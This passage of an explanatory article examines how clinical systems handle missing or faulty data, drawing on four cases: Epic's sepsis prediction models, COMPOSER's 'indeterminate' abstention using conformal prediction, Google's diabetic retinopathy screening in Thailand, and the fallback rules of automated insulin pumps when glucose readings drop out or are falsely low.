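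Yang and colleagues offer a framework and some formal arguments, but no new patient data. In their most demanding test, clinicians judge from the record as it stood at each moment whether a patient's decline was already recognisable. This would take a lot of work. Checking the purpose of each input would take much less, and it would have raised doubts about using antibiotics as an input to an early warning of sepsis.

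### More alerts from fewer patients

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patient population. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" when a model performs worse because new cases differ from those it was trained on. Unlike the infrastructure shift in the infection model, this can happen even when every value arrives correctly and on time.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how often the original model's score reached 6 at hospitals in four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week beginning three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it.

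| Daily average | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this accounts for only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer counted would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

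Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Severe COVID-19 can damage organs as other infections do, so some of these patients may well have had sepsis. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alert mainly for bacterial sepsis, which is treated with antibiotics. So even an accurate alert could have prompted the wrong response, when nurses had little time to spare.

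Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The rise in alerts coincided with the pause, so the nurses' reports appear to have been accurate.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports no jump in alerts from the sepsis models at its two German hospitals during the pandemic, although the accuracy of the predicted risks did shift. The developers had removed inputs that typically appear after a doctor suspects sepsis. This may explain why alerts did not jump, but so may differences in the hospitals and patients. The sepsis labels came from discharge codes, which don't record time of onset, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after doctors recognised the sepsis.

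### Pausing the alert and retraining the model

Nurses at Michigan detected the problem, and people with authority over the software paused the alerts. The model itself did not adapt. Its weights were the same before and after the pause, and it would have kept producing high scores for as long as the hospital ran it. The pause protected staff from the extra alarms but also stopped the correct ones. That loss was probably small, since the model had a sensitivity of 20% before any sign of treatment. Michigan later resumed the original model's alerts and used them until it switched to the revised version in late 2024.

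The hospital could instead have raised the alert threshold, which requires only a count of recent scores. A high enough threshold would have brought alerts back to 953 a day, but it would not have changed how the model ranked patients. If COVID-19 patients scored higher than patients with bacterial sepsis, raising the threshold would have first removed the alerts the hospital most wanted to keep, those for bacterial sepsis.

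Retraining could change the ranking, but it requires outcome labels, which record whether each past patient developed sepsis and also arrive late. Billing codes arrive after discharge, and a hospital can't be sure that a patient avoided sepsis during a stay until the stay ends. In the data from Kamran and colleagues, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, or about 11 days. When Michigan paused the alert, many of the COVID-19 patients admitted in the previous two weeks would still have been in hospital. A model retrained on the completed stays would have learned disproportionately from people who recovered or died quickly.

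Labels can be wrong even if developers wait until they are complete. Common definitions of sepsis require a culture and antibiotics, so if doctors give antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, some of those patients may count as sepsis cases. An alert can also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later confirm it. If early treatment prevents organ damage, the record shows no sepsis, and a retrained model may rate similar patients as low risk.

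A label's timestamp can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. A model trained to predict Sepsis-3 an hour or two ahead could therefore be accurate and still alert hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

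### What changed in the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the use of antibiotics as an input among the original's likely weaknesses and write that the revision addressed such concerns.

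They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it, and used Sepsis-3 as the outcome. The original model ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, while the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. They then repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

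| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Sepsis cases excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20.0% |

The drop was 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the original model in the earlier Michigan study. This is good evidence that the revised version depends much less on doctors having acted first. But the two drops aren't strictly comparable, because the new study included emergency patients, many of whom went home within hours and were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

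Staff also saw the revised model's alerts. When an alert led a doctor to order a culture, the alert necessarily came before the first sign of suspicion, which could make the model look better at early prediction than it was. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such alerts may have inflated its accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch. Their definition of sepsis is a harder limit to overcome, because it covers only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics and so leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated.

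The last column of the table shows a remaining dependence on missing data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is not yet available. In effect, the model abstains, as some other sepsis models do by design. The study excluded patients who met Sepsis-3 in that hour without a blood count. It then set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, sensitivity is

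$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.301) = 42\%$$

at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that staff needed no alert. For the others, how soon the model can help depends on how fast the hospital can draw blood and run the test.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. Across 31,951 stays, AUROC was 0.86 when they used one high score per patient, much as in the four-system study. They also evaluated the model hourly, comparing each patient's highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis followed in the next eight. This hourly evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

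The four-system study also evaluated individual predictions, and its AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 or higher at every site. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Both high scores and sepsis were most common soon after arrival, which raises measured accuracy when all hours are pooled but not when each hour is analyzed separately.

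Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions to staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The same setting could interfere with recovery from a data fault. If an outdated value triggers a false alert at 06:00 and a nurse dismisses it, a dangerous result that arrives at 11:00 can raise the score, but no new alert will appear until 14:00.

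Epic took four years to replace the original model with a revised one, and each hospital has to install the new version and decide whether to tune it. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

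## Systems that decline to answer when data are inadequate

Epic's advice to disregard early scores when there is no blood count is a simple form of abstention, in which a system withholds an output when the data do not support one. That advice covers one missing test in one hour, whereas COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks all of a patient's inputs together every hour. If they differ too much from the cases the model handled well in development, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

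*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. The team trained and tested it on 515,720 patient encounters in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two American health systems, one in San Diego and the other at Emory.

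### Old measurements that fade

COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, along with background details such as age. When an hour brings no new value for one of them, the software carries the last value forward. If there is no earlier value, it uses an average. Up to this point it works much like the ward scores, but it then multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the value's age. In simplified form, the weight is

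$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\alpha^2 \delta / 24}}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement and $\alpha$ is a number that the network learns separately for each variable. A larger $\alpha$ makes the value fade faster. These are the weights for two illustrative values of $\alpha$:

| Age of measurement | Weight if α = 1 | Weight if α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.88 | 0.54 |
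| 24 hours | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 48 hours | 0.24 | under 0.01 |

The developers rescaled every variable so that its average is 0. If a patient's last lactate was two standard deviations above average and $\alpha = 1$, the network receives a value about 1.1 standard deviations above average a day later, and about 0.5 above after two days. The method starts with the last value and gradually replaces it with the average. This limits the harm from an outdated normal result, but it also makes a dangerous result look milder if nobody repeats the test.

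The weighting corrects for delay only if the software measures $\delta$ from the time the sample was collected. If it measures from the time the result arrived, a lactate result that was delayed five hours by a stalled interface gets full weight.

Shashikumar and colleagues designed this layer so that the network could account for how old a value is without learning from how often staff measure it. Staff measure more often when they are worried about a patient, but the frequency also depends on each hospital's routines, so a model that relies on it may not work elsewhere. They gave up some of this information in the hope of making the model easier to move between hospitals.

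### Comparing a patient with stored examples

The system decides whether to abstain using conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case is typical of a stored collection. The network condenses the patient's inputs into a list of 40 numbers, then compares this list with two collections of stored lists, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The nonconformity of case $i$ is minus the sum of its similarities to all the others:

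$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Here $H_i$ is the list of numbers for case $i$. A higher (less negative) $\eta$ means a less typical case. The software calculates $\eta$ for the new patient and for every stored example, then finds the share of the $M$ stored examples that are at least as atypical as the patient:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of stored examples with } \eta_i \geq \eta_{\text{new}}}{M}$$

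COMPOSER calculates a risk score if $p$ is above 0.05 for either collection. Otherwise, the result is indeterminate.

Here is an invented example with four stored sepsis cases and lists of only two numbers, so that each case is an arrow on a flat page. The stored arrows point at 0°, 10°, 20° and 40°. Patient A's arrow points at 35° and patient B's at 80°. For patient B,

$$\eta = -(\cos 80° + \cos 70° + \cos 60° + \cos 40°) = -(0.17 + 0.34 + 0.50 + 0.77) = -1.78.$$

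| | η with patient A | η with patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored case at 0° | −3.51 | −2.86 |
| Stored case at 10° | −3.74 | −3.18 |
| Stored case at 20° | −3.83 | −3.36 |
| Stored case at 40° | −3.57 | −3.34 |
| New patient | −3.69 | −1.78 |
| **p** | **2/4 = 0.5** | **0/4 = 0** |

Patient A gets a score because two of the four stored cases are less typical than A. Patient B is less typical than all four, so B gets a score only if B is more typical of the non-sepsis collection.

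In standard conformal prediction, a cut-off of 0.05 rejects about 5% of new cases from the same population as the stored ones. COMPOSER rejected far more, probably because its stored examples are not a random sample. The developers chose them by how many values were missing and how wrong the model's prediction had been, tuning both cut-offs for the best results. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that the patient is unusual, the data are sparse, or the patient resembles cases the model previously got wrong.

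### How often COMPOSER abstained

COMPOSER abstained in 14% to 25% of patient-hours, depending on the group of patients. It did so about half as often in the hours that counted as septic:

| Share of hours indeterminate | Non-septic hours | Septic hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

In the median group, COMPOSER abstained in every septic hour for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis. It raised at least one correct alarm for over 90% of patients with sepsis in every group.

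The hourly accuracy figures appear to exclude the hours in which the model abstained. They cover about 4.9 million hours, whereas the model processed more than 6 million, and the difference is about the number of abstentions. If those hours were excluded, the hourly sensitivity in intensive care falls from about 80% to closer to 70% when all septic hours are counted.

In Emory's intensive care units, a simpler neural network produced 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER produced 0.043, a drop of 85%. For a 20-bed unit, that is a fall from about six an hour to fewer than one. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label, but the simpler network also lacked the age weighting, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Abstention removed only about a quarter of the non-septic hours, so it could explain most of the drop only if the false alarms had been heavily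 concentrated in those hours.

The share of alarms that were correct is also inconsistent with the reported drop in false alarms. It rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, but removing most of the false alarms at a similar sensitivity should have raised it much more.

San Diego was also running Epic's original sepsis model. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than Epic's model. In the emergency department, where the hospital later deployed COMPOSER, the two rates were almost the same, at 0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.05 for Epic's model.

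### Deaths before and after deployment

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in San Diego on December 7, 2022. It recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every hour and, when a nurse opened the chart of a patient above the threshold, showed an alert with the main reasons for the score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 705 days before that date with 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

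In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the alert and 9.5% after. To estimate what mortality would have been without the alert, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the earlier months, allowing for season, age, illness and how busy the departments were. The model predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference between 11.4% and 9.5% gives the reported benefit of 22 deaths avoided. The fall from the earlier rate of 10.3% amounts to only about nine deaths, so more than half of the benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction is reasonable, since the live period fell mostly in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but five months is a short time to test it.

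Other results support a real effect. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the alert was introduced after six months of preparation that included staff education. The study had no comparison group from the same period and did not look for harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

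As in the RWJBarnabas study, more mild cases could also have lowered mortality. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days, and the alert may have led them to do so more often. Sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter may explain the rise. Patients' organ function and lactate at onset were also about the same in both periods, so milder cases are probably not the main reason mortality fell.

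Boussina and colleagues do not report how often COMPOSER abstained in live use or what happened to the patients for whom it abstained. The lower mortality is evidence for the alert programme as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the effect of abstention.

### What happens after "indeterminate"

In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how clinicians should treat indeterminate patients differently from those with low scores. They suggested separating patients with sparse data from those with other unusual features and giving clinicians advice for each group, such as ordering more laboratory tests.

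The main text of the 2024 study does not mention any such advice. It describes the alert for high scores in detail, including the four responses a nurse could choose, but does not report whether an indeterminate result was shown to nurses. If it was not, the nurse saw no alert, just as for a patient at low risk. Abstention would then have reduced false alarms, but no one would have been told that the patient was unmonitored.

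COMPOSER can score the patient again at the next hourly run and gives new measurements full weight, so the design allows recovery within about an hour of fresh data arriving. Neither study measured whether this happens or reported how long indeterminate spells last, how many follow one another, or which new measurements end them. The reported percentages do not distinguish patients who lacked a score for one hour from those who lacked one all night. Even when scoring resumes, an alert may not follow, because the software suppresses further alerts for a patient for 8 or 12 hours after a nurse responds to one.

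It is also uncertain whether COMPOSER would abstain during a broken feed. If the laboratory interface failed, every laboratory value would move towards the average, and a patient with average values might closely resemble the stored records of patients without sepsis. The 2021 results come from ordinary records in which no feed was deliberately cut. San Diego watches for such problems with a dashboard that tracks the median of each input against set limits, and staff check the model's accuracy every two weeks. The developers also proposed using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results as a trigger for updating the model. A sudden jump in that rate could also reveal a data fault.

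*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, COMPOSER-LLM, which looks for more information before deciding about patients whose data look familiar but whose risk score is close to the alert threshold. The system alerts at once if the score is above 0.75. If the score is from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. The system then alerts only if sepsis ranks among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The paper doesn't describe the same search for patients whose result is indeterminate.

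In a silent trial of 754 emergency visits in 2024, sensitivity stayed at 70.8%, while the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. But the scoring rules favoured the new system. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five explanations, but for patients without it, an alert counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so some unnecessary alerts would not have counted as false.

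COMPOSER-LLM requires at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours, and a clinical note. Alerts for borderline patients may therefore be delayed until someone starts writing the note. In live use, the system uses unfinished notes, which shortens the delay.

*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used COMPOSER scores to sort patients with suspected sepsis into "probable" cases, who scored 6 or more on a scale of 0 to 11, and "possible" cases, who scored lower. A future alert that used these two groups would need a third for patients whose data are inadequate. Otherwise, those patients would be classed as "possible" cases by default.

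### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

In San Diego, a patient without a score was still in an emergency department with nurses and doctors nearby. In Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand, patients had a much harder time reaching a specialist when the system declined to answer. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists.

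Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically took one to two weeks. Nurses could often tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. The new system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

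The system rejected photographs below a set quality to protect its accuracy. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives rejection rates of 8% to 39%, presumably across clinics.

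Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and some were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them.

Slow internet connections caused a separate problem. The system processed images on remote servers, so a clinic with a poor connection had to wait for each upload even when the photograph was good. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours. The system had adequate data and did not need to abstain, but the result came too late to be much use.

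Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records instead of automatically seeing the patient. A specialist can sometimes read a photograph that the software can't, so the change spared some patients the journey.

A larger study in the Thai screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because their image was unreadable. Specialists also checked every image for safety,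 so the system saved them no time during the study.

### Whether abstaining is safer

The argument for abstention is that people may act on a wrong answer. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that when many values are missing, a patient without obvious signs of sepsis may get a low score that gives staff false confidence. A clear "no result" leaves staff as alert as before. There was a similar reason for the eye-screening system to reject blurred photographs, since a false all-clear could send home someone who was losing their sight.

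However, the clinics with the worst light and slowest connections lose the most support, and they often have the fewest specialists to take over. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company developing a similar system, told MIT Technology Review that such tools should be part of a process in which people discuss uncertainty rather than simply reject it.

Much depends on what happens after the system rejects a patient's images. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease that needs a specialist, and the system rejects the images of 210 people, including 21 with the disease.

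- If the software had to answer anyway and missed 30% of the disease in poor images, about six people would go home with a false all-clear.
- If every rejected patient must travel, none of those six is missed at this stage, provided they all make the trip, but 189 people without the disease travel too.
- If a specialist reviews the rejected images first, the specialist looks at 210 sets of photographs instead of 1,000, and most of the 189 may be able to stay at home.

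Automatic referral thus causes about 30 unnecessary journeys for each missed case it prevents. That may be worthwhile to save someone's sight, but the benefit shrinks if patients don't go. If only 60% of the rejected patients made the journey, about eight of the 21 with disease would go unseen, more than the six the software would have missed by guessing.

Abstention is therefore safer when someone else can take over in time and knows they need to. The revised Thai procedure met both conditions as long as specialists had time to review the images. In San Diego, staff were available, but it is unclear from the published studies whether anyone told them that the model had stopped scoring a patient.

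## Automated insulin delivery when the glucose sensor drops out

An insulin pump can't safely stop delivering insulin for long. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and without it they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. A pump that sets doses automatically therefore needs a rule for how much insulin to give when glucose readings stop arriving. Manufacturers write that rule in advance and print it in the user guide.

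An automated insulin delivery system links a glucose sensor on the skin, a control algorithm and a pump. Control-IQ, the algorithm in the t:slim X2 pump, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin every five minutes (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2023). According to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control IQ supplement*, the algorithm raises the basal rate, the steady background supply of insulin, if it predicts glucose above 8.9 mmol/L (160 mg/dL). Above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), it gives an extra correction dose. Later readings show the effect of each dose and the algorithm adjusts again, so engineers call the system a closed loop.

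People who use these systems still have to request insulin for meals, but the pump delivers the other doses without anyone's approval. Unlike a wrong sepsis alert, which a nurse can ignore, a wrong insulin dose has usually been delivered before anyone could question it.

### The fallback rules of three pumps

Of the three systems compared here, the MiniMed 780G has the most detailed rules. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* describes automatic control, a temporary fixed rate, and a Manual mode in which the pump follows a basal program that the wearer has set. The pump moves between these states as follows:

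| From | To | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Fixed rate | No reading for more than five minutes, or readings that look doubtful |
| Fixed rate | Automatic | Readings resume, or the wearer enters a fingerstick result if the pump asks for one |
| Fixed rate | Manual | Four hours at the fixed rate |
| Manual | Automatic | Readings are available, the wearer enters a new fingerstick result, and no manual dose is in progress |

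A fingerstick measures glucose in a drop of blood, using a separate meter. The pump bases the fixed rate on the wearer's past insulin delivery, and the rate is intended to minimise the risk of low blood sugar. While the pump delivers insulin at this rate, the screen can show a countdown to Manual mode.

The Omnipod 5 is a tubeless pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin. Its "adaptive rate" is an hourly baseline calculated from the wearer's insulin use in recent weeks. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) calls the pump's fallback state "Automated: Limited". The Control-IQ rules in the table come from Tandem Diabetes Care's guide to software version 7.8, which predates the company's current Control-IQ+.

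| | Omnipod 5 | Control-IQ | MiniMed 780G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback starts after | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Insulin during fallback | The lower of the manual program and the adaptive rate | The wearer's programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour | Fixed rate from delivery history |
| What the wearer is told | "Limited" on the screen, alarm after an hour | Alert, repeated every 5 minutes | Dashes instead of a reading, alert after 30 minutes |
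| Longest fallback | No limit | No limit | 4 hours |
| Return to automatic control | When readings resume | When readings resume | When readings resume, but after 4 hours only with a fingerstick |

During the first 20 minutes without readings, Control-IQ continues to adjust the basal rate and can still give correction doses. The Omnipod makes an exception if it had already paused insulin for low or falling glucose before it lost the signal. In that case, it extends the pause until an hour has passed without readings, then restarts at the fallback rate.

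A fallback rate can be out of date, because someone who has relied on automatic control for a year may not have revised the manual program in that time. The 780G checks for this and warns the wearer if the program would deliver much more insulin than they typically need, even before the pump needs to switch to it. The Omnipod limits the same risk by using the lower of two rates. Control-IQ's cap of 3 units an hour mainly protects people with low or moderate needs from extreme settings, though 3 units would still be far too much for many of them.

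### A 40-minute dropout at night

A hypothetical patient uses 48 units of insulin a day. The formulas in NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) give a basal rate of 1.0 unit an hour and an estimated glucose drop of about 35 mg/dL per unit of insulin. The Omnipod's adaptive rate for this patient is 0.8 units an hour. At 02:00 the patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising, and the controller has raised delivery to 1.6 units an hour. The patient then rolls over and blocks the sensor's signal until 02:40.

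| Time | Omnipod 5 | Control-IQ | MiniMed 780G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:05 | No new reading | Still adjusting insulin | Dashes appear, fixed rate starts |
| 02:20 | Enters Limited at 0.8 units an hour | Falls to 1.0 unit an hour, alert sounds | Fixed rate continues |
| 02:30 | No alarm | Alert continues | Lost-signal alert |
| 02:40 | Automatic control resumes | Automatic control resumes | Automatic control resumes |

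If the controller would otherwise have stayed at 1.6 units an hour, the Control-IQ wearer misses 0.20 units between 02:20 and 02:40, and the Omnipod wearer misses 0.27. Their glucose ends up roughly 7 and 9 mg/dL higher than it would have been, a small effect for 20 minutes without control. The Omnipod wearer probably sleeps through the episode because the missing-readings alarm sounds only after an hour.

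The rules differ more if the last reading was 58 mg/dL. The Omnipod always pauses insulin below 60, so it gives none for the full 40 minutes. By its general rule, Control-IQ returns to 1.0 unit an hour at 02:20 and delivers 0.33 units by 02:40, enough to lower glucose by another 12 mg/dL. Its low-glucose alert should have warned the patient before the signal failed, but a patient who slept through it would be safer with the Omnipod's rule. Pausing insulin for too long risks ketoacidosis, so the Omnipod limits the pause to an hour.

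A wearer may also have data that the pump lacks. Insulet warns that a Dexcom sensor can lose contact with the pod while the Dexcom app on the wearer's phone still receives readings. The pod would then deliver insulin without the current glucose reading shown on the phone.

### Time outside automatic control

NHS Forth Valley's goal for Control-IQ users is to spend more than 90% of the time in automation. A wearer who just met it could still spend almost 2.4 hours a day outside automatic control. That might be seven 20-minute gaps or one long gap overnight, which would affect glucose differently. The percentage also depends on what counts as automation. Insulet treats Limited as a state within Automated Mode, so the percentage of time in that mode is a poor measure of dropouts unless it excludes time in Limited.

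In two randomised trials described in Tandem's guide, 190 people aged 6 to 71 used Control-IQ for four to six months. The recorded cases of high blood sugar and ketosis (a build-up of ketones that can precede ketoacidosis) were attributed to failed infusion sites, defective cartridges, illness or user error, and none to lost sensor readings. The true share of users who would have such an event because of lost readings could still be as high as about 1.6%, and dropouts could have worsened glucose control without causing an event serious enough to record.

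The trials are weaker evidence about whether exits from automatic control lead people to stop using the system. All 168 participants in the trial of teenagers and adults completed it, but trial volunteers are often more motivated and better supported than other users. The 780G's return rule is more demanding, since a wearer who loses the signal for over four hours at night has to prick a finger before automatic control can resume. Having to do this often would plausibly discourage people, although the fingerstick also gives the pump an independent check on the sensor.

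### False low readings from Libre 3 sensors

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors after finding in internal testing that they could give falsely low glucose readings. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of January 7, 2026, and classifies the recall as Class I.

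The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, which reproduces the first public notice, put the totals as of November 14 at 736 serious injuries and the same seven deaths. Publicity can prompt people to report earlier injuries, so the rise in reported injuries does not necessarily mean that faulty sensors were still causing harm at the same rate. About 60 of the injuries known by early December, and none of the deaths, had occurred in the United States.

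The Omnipod 5 works with the Libre 3 Plus, but the FDA does not say how many of those injured used an automated pump. It describes people who saw a falsely low glucose reading and then ate too much carbohydrate, or skipped or delayed insulin. An automated pump can wrongly withhold or delay insulin in response to the same reading without any action by the user.

The Omnipod's dropout rule shows why a timer would not catch this fault. If $t_{\text{last}}$ is the time of the latest reading, the pod enters Limited when

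$$t - t_{\text{last}} > 20 \text{ minutes}.$$

The condition does not include the glucose value. Suppose a wearer's true glucose is 240 mg/dL and a faulty sensor reports 58 every five minutes. The pod pauses insulin because 58 is below 60, and the condition is never true because the latest reading is never more than five minutes old. The false readings are more dangerous here than no readings, because the pod would have restarted insulin within an hour if the sensor had stopped reporting.

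The effects could also outlast the sensor. With each new pod, the Omnipod recalculates its adaptive rate from the insulin the wearer has recently received. If falsely low readings reduced delivery for several days and the wearer did not make up the difference with manual doses, the next pod could start with too low a rate. Replacing the sensor would correct the readings at once, but the rate would recover only as the Omnipod built up new insulin history.

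Sensors can also read too high, which can lead a pump or a person to give too much insulin and cause low blood sugar. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reported an earlier Class I recall of some Libre 3 sensors over the risk of severe low blood sugar.

### Checking readings against their effects

A system needs other evidence about the patient's glucose to catch a plausible but wrong reading. The Omnipod checks whether its own actions have had the expected effect. If it has paused insulin for a long time and the readings have barely changed, it sounds a "Check blood glucose" alarm. Newer pods also enter Limited at that point, which should restart insulin at the fallback rate. According to the guide, wearers should do a fingerstick before tapping OK, but a tired wearer could presumably tap OK without one, and the pod would go back to dosing from the faulty sensor's readings.

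The 780G prompts the wearer for a fingerstick result after three to six hours at minimum delivery, depending on the reason, or seven hours at maximum delivery. It also compares each fingerstick result with the sensor reading and rejects the calibration if the two differ too much. After two rejections in a row, it alerts the wearer to change the sensor. The guide is unclear about another of the pump's checks. The main chapter describes an alert for sensor readings that may be too low, but the alert text in the appendix warns that true glucose may be lower than the reading, which would mean the reading is too high.

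These checks work best on large, lasting errors. If a sensor reads 110 mg/dL when the true value is 170, a pump might give slightly too little insulin for days without reaching a limit.

A faulty check can also cut off insulin the wearer needs, even when no glucose data are missing. In April 2026, Tandem issued a correction for some of its Mobi pumps because a software fault could trigger false motor-failure alerts and stop insulin delivery. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know* reported four serious injuries.

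### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA regulates algorithms such as Control-IQ as interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, which can work with compatible sensors and pumps from different makers. Each manufacturer must meet special controls, which are requirements written for this type of device. These include showing that treatment stays safe when communication with a connected device fails and when it returns, and that the system handles and logs events during the gap. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance records, lists Limited as an operating mode of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, so the fallback was part of the product the FDA cleared.

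The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers a wider range of devices that adjust treatment automatically from a patient's measurements. Unlike the special controls, it is not binding. It advises manufacturers to plan for missing and faulty sensor signals, design fallback modes, and consider whether users will notice a mode change and be able to take over.

### Applying the rules to decision support

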